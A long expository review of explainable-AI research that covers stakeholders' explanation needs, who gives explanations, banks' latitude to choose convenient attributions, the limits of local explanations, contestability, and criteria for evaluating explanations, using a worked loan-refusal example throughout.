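People who seek explanations have needs at three levels. The most general are the long-term goals of understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, deciding what to do with an output, justifying a decision to someone else, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The lowest level is five tasks a person can carry out directly, such as judging how reliable one prediction is or spotting discriminatory behaviour. The same task can serve several objectives. For instance, spotting discrimination helps an applicant contest a refusal,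 an auditor check compliance and a developer improve the model.

On this view, two refused applicants may have little in common except their role. Even if both want to contest the decision, one might be a statistician who can work through the full formula, and the other a freelancer who knows from experience how irregular earnings look to a bank. Either may notice errors that the developer would miss, such as a "missed payment" that was really a disputed bill. Suresh and colleagues draw on research in which local people take part as investigators. These people often spot errors sooner than outside experts because they suffer the consequences.

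The separation also helps researchers choose participants. If doctors are hard to recruit, medical students might stand in for them, since they share some of the same formal knowledge. But a study of loan explanations may give misleading results if the participants have no experience like that of real applicants. The levels of need also suggest what to measure. Tasks such as spotting a discriminatory rule suit controlled comparisons, because researchers can count how many people succeed. Observation and conversation work better for objectives such as contesting a decision, because people pursue them in very different ways.

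Suresh and colleagues tested their vocabulary on 58 papers about interpretability, with at least two of them classifying each paper. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Improving a model and justifying decisions each appeared in 21 papers, while contesting a decision appeared in seven and finding out how one's data is used in six. The papers on those last two objectives mostly gave legal reasons why people should have such explanations, and few offered a way to produce them. Some papers described explanations meant to persuade the user, a purpose that didn't fit the scheme because it is the company's goal rather than the seeker's.

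This test shows that the vocabulary fits what researchers write about, but researchers may be wrong about what people need. The scheme is also unwieldy, because nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, not counting people who have several of each, and no evaluator can test an explanation for all of them. Dhar and colleagues use a simpler version in their design process, a table that lists each type of stakeholder with separate columns for domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goal. Researchers would have to ask people to find out which combinations occur in practice.

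### What professionals asked for

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average and followed seven set questions, including how someone had explained the system to them and what they needed to know to do their job properly. The researchers turned the answers into a Stakeholder Playbook for nine groups. They call its entries "desirements", because they record what people wish they had and are not yet specifications that an engineer could build from. The Playbook also lists the people and materials that each group needs access to, and adds cautions for designers. These are some of the entries:

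| Group | What they want explained | Access needs and cautions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | The system's biases, assumptions and limits | Need access to engineers they trust |
| Buyers of systems | The training data, and whether the model suits the data it will meet in use | Need vendors who don't oversimplify |
| Developers | When extra data stops being worth having | Need examples typical of real use |
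| Trainers | Edge cases, where the system is near its limits | None listed |
| System evaluators | How inputs relate to outputs, and what the performance measures mean | Not all of them need to understand the algorithms |
| End-users | How the system works overall, and why it gave a particular output | Some don't care how it works; explaining has to continue as the data and the work change |

Only about half of the 18 people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations, and better ones than they were getting, though the researchers had expected everyone to. Three interviewees said outright that they wanted to know how the AI works, and four said that they or others in their position didn't need the technical details. But 11 described situations where people do need them. The researchers attribute these contradictions to differences in skills, immediate goals and ways of thinking,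 and to the fact that most people have more than one role.

When interviewees did want to know something, they asked more often about the data than about the system's inner workings. They asked what data the system was trained on, what biases the data contained and whether it matched their own situation. They also spoke more about how a system works in general than about single decisions, which are what most XAI systems explain. A loan officer could not learn from the feature attribution or the counterfactual for the refused loan whether the bank had trained its model on customers like this one. Many interviewees preferred to try out inputs or talk to someone. One had gone to the engineers in person, and another had learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from any official explanation.

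Sixteen of the 18 had worked in more than one role, and four described themselves as end-users although their main job was now something else. They made more remarks about what others needed to understand than about their own needs. Some wanted to understand a system mainly so that they could explain it to someone else, as trainers and analysts who brief commanders have to. This matters for evaluation because a loan officer might understand the explanation for a refused loan well enough to answer questions about it, but still be unable to explain it to someone else. A better test would have the officer explain the refusal to a second person, and then question that person.

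The overlap between roles also complicates products that offer one explanation per role. IBM's AI Explainability 360 demonstration, for example, has different displays for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. Hoffman and colleagues found that people in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation, and that people in the same role could want different ones. Letting users switch between displays would help in both cases.

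Half of the interviewees did not particularly want explanations, but the small, unusual sample limits this finding. Sixteen of the 18 interviewees were men, all had postgraduate degrees, many had worked with military systems, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts. None of the nine groups in the Playbook consists of people affected by a system's decisions, such as refused applicants, who cannot ask a trusted engineer or stop using the tool as professionals often can.

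### Clinicians, developers, patients and regulators

In medicine, people's needs differ more sharply, partly because they need explanations at different times. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes expert users, such as clinicians, from "prediction-recipients", such as patients, who are the subject of a system's predictions but don't use it. Regulators are neither, but they approve the system and oversee its use. The scheme has eight classes, including insurers and courts, which most other schemes leave out. It also sorts explanations by whether they come before, with or after a prediction. A regulator deciding whether to approve a tumour-detection system would need a global explanation before any hospital uses it. A clinician would need a local one while the patient is waiting, and a court might need one years later.

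Clinicians often need an explanation they can use with other people. In interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues, cited by Suresh and colleagues, clinicians in intensive care units and emergency departments wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. To do that, they first had to understand the prediction themselves, so they needed to know which clinically relevant facts the model had used. Doctors in a study by Cai and colleagues wanted to know a tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them. A patient may need something simpler, such as enough confidence in the recommendation to accept it and explain it to their family.

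Developers and clinicians can disagree about what an explanation is for. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (2023), Bienefeld and colleagues studied 112 developers and clinicians who were designing an explainable decision aid together. The developers wanted to be able to interpret the model and looked for the truth in the data, while the clinicians wanted clinically plausible results and looked to the patient for the truth.

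One explanation may not satisfy both the developer and the clinician. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk partly because a nurse took the blood sample at three in the morning. An attribution that reveals this is useful to the developer, who may have found a flaw, or a real pattern if night-time samples tend to come from patients who are already seriously ill. The clinician sees a reason that makes no medical sense and may stop trusting the system. If the developer then switches to a method that shows only medically sensible reasons, the clinician will be happier but less well informed. Preece and colleagues warned that attributions highlighting meaningless features can make a system seem alien to users, and that convincing ones can confirm what users already believe unless the explanation also includes counterfactual cases.

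Clinical plausibility is therefore a risky measure of an explanation's quality on its own, even though clinicians ask for it. It can still help check the model, because a clinician who finds a reason implausible may have noticed an error that the developer can't see in the data. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the clinician has a way to report the problem to the developer.

### From questions to requirements

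Developers have to ask people what they want to know, because neither a job title nor a role determines it. Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, offers a procedure for this called the Framework for Generating Context-Dependent Requirements. Patel tried it on a series of real crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. The 26 interviewees included drivers, legal experts and AI developers, and also pedestrians and first responders, who might be in the path of such a car without having chosen to use one.

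In the framework, the developer identifies and recruits stakeholders, then consults them to establish what information would answer their questions. The developer turns that information into detailed requirements for an explainable model and looks for existing methods that might meet them. Two classifications help with this work. One draws on the social sciences and humanities to sort what people explain to each other and how, and the other sorts the available XAI methods.

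Patel groups the questions by the action that needs explaining. The car perceives its surroundings, steers and brakes, and warns the driver and disengages, while its designers design and train the model. A lawyer who asks whether the system warned the driver in time is asking about warning and disengagement, and would need a time-stamped record of every warning and of the moment of disengagement, much like the log that the IEEE draft specifies for accident investigators. A feature attribution would not help the lawyer. A first responder who asks why the car did not recognise a parked fire engine is asking about perception, and might need a method that shows which parts of the camera image the model relied on.

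No explanation of a single output can fully answer a question about the designers' actions. If the first responder then asks why the company hadn't trained the model on more pictures of parked fire engines, only people at the company can say. McDermid and colleagues argue more generally that an XAI method can show that a feature has a large weight in a model, but a justification for that weight has to refer to human decisions during training.

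Patel analyses two of the interviewees individually, and they asked about different things. The analysis of interviewee 1 covers all four kinds of action. The analysis of interviewee 25 covers perception, steering and braking, and the designers' work, but not warnings or disengagement. A developer who consulted only interviewee 25 might have written no requirement about disengagement, although it was a defining feature of these crashes. Interviewing only one person from each role would carry a similar risk.

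Patel concludes that the type of AI system and the context both matter, but that whether an explanation is relevant and sufficient depends most on the needs of the person receiving it. The evidence for this is a single use case and a proof-of-concept test, which show that the framework can sort very different questions and turn them into requirements with candidate methods. Only an application-grounded evaluation could establish whether the resulting explanations would satisfy the pedestrians, lawyers and first responders who asked the questions.

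## How does it matter who gives the explanation?

Only the car company could answer the first responder's question about training pictures, but most questions about an AI system have several possible givers. They differ in what they know, what they can disclose and what they gain from explaining, so the same question can get different answers. For the refused loan, the main candidates are these:

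| Giver | Information available | Limits on disclosure | What the giver gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the scoring model | Training data, design choices, known faults | Trade secrets, contracts with customers | Sales, and protection from blame |
| Deployer (the bank) | Lending policy, the cut-off of 40, the applicant's file | Supplier contracts, other customers' privacy, fear of applicants gaming the score | Fewer disputes and a good reputation |
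| Front-line employee (the loan officer) | How they used the score, what the applicant told them | The bank's rules, and what appears on the screen | A short, friendly conversation |
| Independent auditor | Whatever their access lets them test | Confidentiality agreements | A fee and a reputation, which may conflict if the bank pays |
| The AI system | The inputs and its own calculation | Whatever the bank has set it to display | Nothing, though it serves the aims of whoever configured it |

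Only the loan officer has evidence of how they used the model's recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that if the officer makes the final decision, an applicant who wants to contest it also needs to know this. The feature attribution would be the same whether the officer followed the score of 22 without opening the file or read the file and agreed.

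An employee can also adapt an explanation to the listener, but people don't always do this well. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, had nine students explain the board game Quarto to another person, and interviewed the students before and afterwards. The students' ideas of what the listener knew began as vague guesses and became firm beliefs. They often stopped explaining even when they thought the listener still had gaps in their knowledge. This is weak evidence about banks, but the students had no reason to hold anything back, so a loan officer with less time and more to lose may leave out more.

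### The bank owes the explanation, but the credit bureau has the records

An AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often in different organisations. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) write that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence.

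Suppose the bank gets the number of missed payments from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records and sells them to lenders. The loan officer sees only a 2 on the screen. The applicant writes to the bank to dispute both payments. The bank can establish that the 2 took 20 points off the applicant's score, but not which bills it refers to. The bureau knows which bills, but it may have to ask the phone company that reported one of them whether the payment was late. The bank therefore can't settle the dispute alone.

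The gap is wider if the bureau sells a score instead of a count. Suppose the bureau's model turns the applicant's payment record into a figure, −20, which the bank adds to its formula. The bank can still truthfully offer the counterfactual that it would have approved the loan if the figure had been −2. But the applicant can't use this, because only the bureau knows what would raise the figure to −2, and it may treat that as a trade secret.

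Jankov and Piernot note that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, thresholds or settings behind a particular result. If a supplier updates the model between a refusal in spring and a complaint in autumn, the bank may not know which version scored the applicant.

Courts that use outside developers' tools have the same problem. Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026) draw on interviews with judges and lawyers in *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, and argue that relying on predictive AI isn't always compatible with the transparency courts need. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on judicial AI, warns that developers' trade secrets and business interests could prevent explanations from being disclosed. It recommends that courts address this with technical and organisational measures during the system's development. Similarly, a bank could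 require access to the bureau's records in its contract, before any applicant complains.

### When the giver and the seeker want different things

A bank that has all the evidence may still not want to share it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, where giver and seeker have the same interests, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants to give them the most helpful explanations it can. A bank that expects an applicant to use an explanation against it would rather give one that is hard to contest. Repeated contact can keep a giver honest, because a wrong explanation makes the seeker trust it less later, but a refused applicant may deal with the bank only once.

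Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Any method that explains it has to make assumptions, and different reasonable assumptions lead to different explanations. In an adversarial context, whoever gives the explanation chooses the assumptions, so a bank can give an explanation that suits it without lying.

They showed this with standard datasets. They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about a person described by 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the attribution, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the ninth input the most. In a credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

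The choice of model matters too. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision about the applicant. On breast cancer data, they found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy from those of a model trained on random labels. A reader could therefore find an explanation convincing even though the model had learned nothing.

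The loan formula is simple enough to show the giver's freedom exactly. The bank can compare the refused applicant (28,000 euros, 45%, two missed) with any customer it has approved:

| Comparison customer | Customer's score | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, 30%, none missed | 66 | −12 | −12 | −20 | Missed payments |
| 55,000 euros, 40%, one missed | 63 | −27 | −4 | −10 | Income |
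| 30,000 euros, 10%, one missed | 62 | −2 | −28 | −10 | Debt ratio |
| 60,000 euros, 25%, two missed | 70 | −32 | −16 | 0 | Income |

In each row, the three contributions add up to the difference between the customer's score and the applicant's 22, so all four explanations are correct. Comparing the applicant with the customer whose debt ratio is 10% makes debt the main reason, because a difference of 35 percentage points, at 0.8 points each, accounts for 28 points of the score difference. The customer who earns 60,000 euros also missed two payments, so a comparison with that customer leaves missed payments out of the explanation. A bank that doubts its payment records could choose this customer, and the applicant would not learn that the disputed payments had counted. A bank that fears its weight on income disadvantages women might choose the customer who earns 30,000 euros. An applicant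 who sees only one letter can't tell whether the bank had such a motive.

If the bank compares the applicant with the average of a group, it still has to choose the group. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example with two groups, which could be men and women. When they compared one person with everyone instead of with that person's own group, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other.

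A regulator could prescribe the method and the comparison group in advance. With a formula like the bank's, this would stop the bank from choosing a convenient comparison for each case. It would help less with a black box, because the bank also chooses the model, and models of similar accuracy can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to leave the deployer no discretion would have to forbid black boxes and require simple or otherwise constrained models.

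Their experiments show what a self-interested explanation giver could do, but not how often banks do it. They also treat the developer and the deployer as one party because the two typically have aligned interests. This overstates the bank's power in the credit chain, because when a bank buys its scores, the bureau can choose among explanations that the bank can't compute.

### How much can one explanation rule out?

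Even an honest giver may have little to offer. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that the giver computes perfectly and offers in good faith. Two of the five researchers, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, also worked on the 2022 paper.

Under their definition, the seeker starts with a set of models that the bank might be using, given everything the seeker already knows. The seeker rules out every model that would have produced a different output for this applicant, then every remaining model to which the explanation wouldn't apply. The test of this second step uses a random sample of other applicants and a list of every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it shortens this list. If the list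 almost certainly stays the same, the seeker has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else.

This requirement is easy to meet, since ruling out a single combination is enough. An explanation that merely repeats the output does not meet it, even though it is perfectly faithful.

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's score is a weighted sum of the three inputs plus a constant. Countless combinations of weights would produce a score of 22. The bank then discloses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each input: +1 per thousand euros of income, −0.8 per point of debt ratio and −10 per missed payment. The constant must therefore be 22 − 28 + 36 + 20 = 50. The applicant now has the whole formula and can calculate anyone's score.

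An applicant who knows nothing about the form of the model learns far less from the same three numbers, which describe only tiny changes around one case. A complicated model could have exactly this gradient at a debt ratio of 45% and give almost any score at 44%. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for straight-line formulas but become uninformative if the formula may contain tiny ripples, even ones that hardly affect any score. An ordinary counterfactual has the same weakness. It shows that the model would approve the applicant at a debt ratio of 22.5%, but a complicated model might refuse again at 22%.

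SHAP uses more of the model, because it depends on the outputs for other cases that share a value with the applicant, such as the same income. It still fails for decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort cases by any number of yes-or-no questions. With enough questions, a tree can put each person in the sample into a tiny compartment of their own and give them any output, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the proofs hold for any finite number of them.

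Extra knowledge about the model can make the same explanations informative:

| Explanation | What it gives the seeker | What the seeker also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes with each input, for this case | That these rates are limited and change only gradually between similar cases |
| SHAP | Each input's share of the output | That the model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
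| Anchor | A rule, and the share of cases under it that get the same output | That the tree has a known maximum depth, or that the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | One changed case with a different output | That the tree has a known maximum depth, or that no closer case would get a different output; a limit on how fast the score can change also works if the bank reports the changed case's score |

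For example, the bank might tell the applicant that a debt ratio of 20% would have given a score of 42, and that changing the ratio by one percentage point never moves the score by more than 0.8. The applicant can then work out that any ratio from 17.5% to 22.5% would be enough if nothing else changed, because the score would be at least 42 − 2.5 × 0.8 = 40. The explanation now covers a range instead of a single case. But the 0.8 limit also comes from the bank, so an applicant who distrusts the bank needs someone independent to confirm it.

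The proofs cover data in tables, not text or language models. They also apply a strict standard by counting an explanation as uninformative if it rules nothing out with certainty. A bank's model may well be smoother than the worst cases in the proofs, in which case a guess based on an explanation would often be right. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code. A developer can test a guess straight away, whereas an applicant may spend a year paying off debts because of a wrong one. Von Luxburg proposes attaching concrete, valid interpretations to explanations, according to an abstract published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) for a talk scheduled for December.

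### What can a distrustful seeker check?

An applicant who thinks the bank is wrong needs evidence that should lead it to reverse its decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined what would oblige a decision maker, by its own standards, to do so. They found that the usual explanations aren't enough, even when combined with sound common sense. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. If that makes no sense, the model must be wrong about somebody similar to the applicant, but it may still be right about the applicant. Most models make some errors, so an error about somebody else gives the bank no reason to reverse this refusal.

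Wrong data is a better ground for contesting the refusal. To use it, the applicant has to see the recorded inputs and be able to try corrected ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. Correcting the records of both missed payments would reverse the refusal, but correcting only one would raise the score to 32, which is too low for approval. If the bank relied on its formula to refuse the loan, it could not reject a corrected result without questioning its own model.

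The applicant can also point to evidence that the model left out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The score of 22 may be right for the data in the file, but the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and the contract is evidence about whether this applicant will. Similarly, a student accused of cheating can show the professor earlier drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history.

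Other models can be evidence too. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 35 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever answer is right, at least 35 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to report such disagreement to the people affected.

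That figure means that the bank's way of choosing a model has at least a 35% chance of picking one that misclassifies this applicant. It doesn't mean that this refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong, because if the applicant is a bad risk, the 65 models that refuse are right. Still, the applicant can fairly object that the outcome depended partly on luck.

Bordt and colleagues advise auditors who can submit cases to a bank's model to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on data the auditors choose. Even full access to the code and training data would not reveal which attribution is correct, but it would allow many other tests. Applicants could do some limited testing themselves by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive.

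All of these checks need the bank's cooperation, except the pooling and the applicant's own documents. The bank has little incentive to cooperate. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data-protection law already entitles people to some of this evidence.

### Whose purpose is served when fewer people appeal?

An explanation can also reduce the wish to check anything. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The researchers' press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), gives these averages on seven-point scales:

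| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

A court could welcome these results. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* (2021), a study of Dutch criminal cases, found that defendants who saw the procedure as fairer had weaker intentions to protest, and suggested that promoting fairness could reduce the number of appeals and their social costs. Some losing parties would also benefit by not spending time and money on a hopeless appeal.

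But a person who has lost a case also needs to know whether the ruling was wrong. An explanation helps if it discourages appeals against sound rulings and encourages appeals against unsound ones. The Dublin researchers report an average for each group and don't compare sound and unsound rulings, so the lower intention to appeal could reflect better judgment or misplaced trust. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which is some evidence of misplaced trust, because a court can make people feel respected whether or not its ruling is right.

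In earlier experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. People seemed to consider human judges fairer mainly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough. This raises a similar doubt, because a clear explanation could make a ruling seem more accurate and thorough without improving its accuracy.

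We don't know what real litigants would do. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the UK justice system and found no study of the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

### Language models as explanation givers

A bank that can't afford to have staff explain every refusal could have a language model do it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showing 128 people charts from five XAI methods in seven decision scenarios, with and without explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the written explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. Both rose in all seven scenarios, and by about the same amount for local and global explanations. People with the least previous exposure to XAI gained the most.

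The gains in how well people felt they understood the system are modest but consistent. Truss and colleagues did not objectively measure whether participants understood it correctly. This matters because, as they note, earlier research found that incorrect explanations can leave people with flawed reasoning even when the AI's advice is right.

The language model worked from an image of each chart and some background information, so its text could be no better than the chart. Suppose the bank gives it a chart of an attribution that compares the applicant with the customer who has an income of 60,000 euros and two missed payments. A fluent and accurate description of that chart would give income as the main reason for the refusal and omit the disputed payments, because their contribution in the chart is zero. The applicant would be more confident but no better able to contest the decision.

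A language model may be better able to explain its own decision, because Mayne and colleagues found signs that models have some special knowledge of themselves. A chatbot that explains a score from a separate credit model lacks this advantage. Self-explanations can still mislead, but an applicant or auditor who can test the model on further cases can catch some errors. They can change one detail, such as the applicant's gender, and check whether the model still follows the principle it gave.

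The deployer also influences such explanations through the instructions it writes. In tests by Kalyvas and colleagues, one change to the instructions made explanations look better but made them less faithful. A bank that adjusts its chatbot's instructions until customers stop complaining could get the same result without anyone intending to mislead them.

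## Which qualities matter for which purpose and use case?

A bank that adjusts its chatbot until customers stop complaining has chosen one of many possible measures of quality. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, where Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented early results from a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 properties that researchers proposed for evaluating explainable AI. Many of these overlap or are synonyms, and others are ambiguous. "Understanding", for instance, can mean that a person understands the explanation, the output or the model. The refused applicant may understand the bank's letter without knowing how the bank scores other people.

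Numerical measures are just as plentiful. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations without human readers, and merged more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, while only one measures how efficiently a method produces its explanations. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The paper also classifies each group by "contextuality", which is how far the metric depends on the model and the data. At the lowest of the five levels, an evaluator needs only the explanation and the input. At higher levels, the evaluator has to change the input, alter the model or build special test data. No level takes the reader into account, so an explanation gets the same score whether it is for an auditor or an applicant.

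*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) distinguishes a property, such as stability, from the metrics that measure it. Two metrics for the same property can lead to different conclusions, and researchers often introduce a metric without stating which property it is for. In a survey for *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, 44.1% of the practitioners surveyed did not know how to assess the quality of an explanation.

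### Twelve criteria and their conflicts

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) condenses the literature into twelve criteria and notes which ones can conflict. The criteria describe the explanation itself and leave out its effects, such as better decisions.

| Criterion | What the explanation does | Can conflict with |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Reflects how the AI reached its output | Stability, coherence |
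| Completeness | Covers everything the AI uses, or helps people understand many of its outputs | Compactness |
| Stability | Stays consistent across similar cases | Faithfulness |
| Compactness | Leaves out whatever is unnecessary | Completeness |
| Uncertainty communication | Shows how confident the AI is | – |
| Interactivity | Answers follow-up questions | – |
| Translucence | Makes its own limits clear, such as the conditions under which it holds | – |
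| Comprehensibility | Is easy to understand | – |
| Actionability | Helps the person decide what to do next | – |
| Coherence | Fits what the person already knows about the subject | Novelty, faithfulness |
| Novelty | Gives the person new or surprising information | Coherence |
| Personalisation | Suits the person's needs and preferences | – |

The debt-ratio counterfactual for the refused loan is faithful, because the bank would have approved the applicant at 22.5%. It is also compact, but it is incomplete because it omits income and missed payments. Adding them would make it less compact. Coherence conflicts with faithfulness when a model relies on something that makes no sense to the reader, such as the time of day when a nurse took a blood sample.

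The conflict between stability and faithfulness is easiest to see in numbers. Take the version of the bank's formula that subtracts a further 6 points from anyone with both a debt ratio above 40% and a missed payment. Two applicants each earn 28,000 euros and have missed two payments, but one has a debt ratio of 40% and the other 41%. These are their Shapley contributions, compared with the typical approved applicant:

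| Debt ratio | Income | Debt ratio's contribution | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −12 | −8 | −20 | −40 |
| 41% | −12 | −11.8 | −23 | −46.8 |

The explanations for two nearly identical people differ noticeably because the model treats the two people differently. Explanations that hid this difference would be more stable but less faithful to the model.

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, take the opposite view, that stability is a prerequisite for faithfulness. This is true when the model treats two cases almost identically, because any large difference between their explanations must then come from the explanation method, but it is not true for the two applicants above. An evaluator therefore needs to check how much the model's behaviour changes between similar cases before counting an unstable explanation as a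 bad one.

### What experts and users wanted for each purpose

Liao and colleagues asked people how important each criterion is for each of six purposes. In a bank, for example, a developer would want to improve the model, and a new loan officer would want to assess its capabilities before relying on it. An experienced officer would want support for a decision. Someone whose data the system uses might want to adapt its settings, a trainee might want to learn about credit risk, and an auditor would want to check the model against the law.

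The first survey covered 35 XAI experts, nearly all of them researchers. Liao and colleagues contacted 25 researchers and asked them to pass the invitation on. They assigned each expert at random to one of five applications: personal investment, loan approval, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether an offender will reoffend. The experts then rated the criteria for each purpose from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), except that two without experience of developing models skipped model improvement. These are the experts' average ratings for eight of the criteria:

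| Criterion | Improve the model | Assess capability | Support a decision | Adapt settings | Learn the subject | Audit the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 |
| Translucence | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.29 | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Uncertainty communication | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 |
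| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 3.86 | 3.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.06 |

Faithfulness and translucence averaged above 4 for every purpose. Completeness varied the most, from 3.11 for decision support, where it ranked last of the twelve qualities, to 4.37 for auditing, where it ranked third. This fits the bank example, where a loan officer with one file can ignore inputs that made no difference to it, while an auditor has to know about all of them. Interactivity ranged from 3.33 for model improvement to 4.31 for adapting settings, with decision support at 4.29. One expert explained the lower rating for model improvement by assuming that anyone who improves a model has the skills to understand its behaviour without asking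 questions.

For the second survey, Liao and colleagues recruited 32 crowd workers with financial investment experience to represent end-users. The workers first learned the criteria from practice tasks about film recommendations. They rated only the investment application and skipped model improvement, which few of them knew anything about.

Faithfulness also had the highest overall average among the crowd workers. The two groups disagreed most clearly about personalisation. For capability assessment, the crowd workers rated it 4.28, tied with comprehensibility as their highest rating, while the experts rated it 3.63. The gap was wider for adapting settings (4.09 against 2.94). The experts rated interactivity higher than the crowd workers did for decision support (4.29 against 3.81). Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation unasked to one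 they have to question. Overall, the two groups valued the criteria differently (p = 0.002), but the purpose's effect on their ratings did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.529). The gap for any single purpose could therefore be partly due to chance.

Among the experts, the importance of each criterion depended significantly on the purpose (p = 0.038). The application made no significant difference (p = 0.371), but with only about seven experts per application, the study is too small to show that an evaluator can ignore whether the system handles loans or diagnoses. Liao and colleagues also chose high-stakes applications, so they could not test whether people want something different when little is at stake. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also recommends starting from the purpose, but lists the medical field, the users and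 the data as also affecting which properties matter.

All these ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. The experts thought auditors need complete explanations, but nobody measured whether such explanations help auditors find more faults. The ratings are more useful for showing what researchers have neglected. Both groups wanted explanations that reveal their own limits and the system's uncertainty, yet few methods provided either. For the refused loan, the counterfactual would be more translucent if it added that the 22.5% target holds only if income stays the same and the applicant misses no more payments.

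### From ratings to a choice of explanation

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would score an explanation on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance rating for the purpose, and add up the results. The example below applies the experts' weights to three explanations of the bank's model, with invented scores from 1 to 5. The chatbot in the last row mentions all three inputs in clear language and answers questions, but it is wrong about how much each input counts in the model.

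| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness | Comprehensibility | Interactivity | Total for auditing | Total for decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 55.4 | 48.5 |
| A counterfactual | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 52.8 | 51.1 |
| An inaccurate chatbot | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 63.3 | 61.0 |

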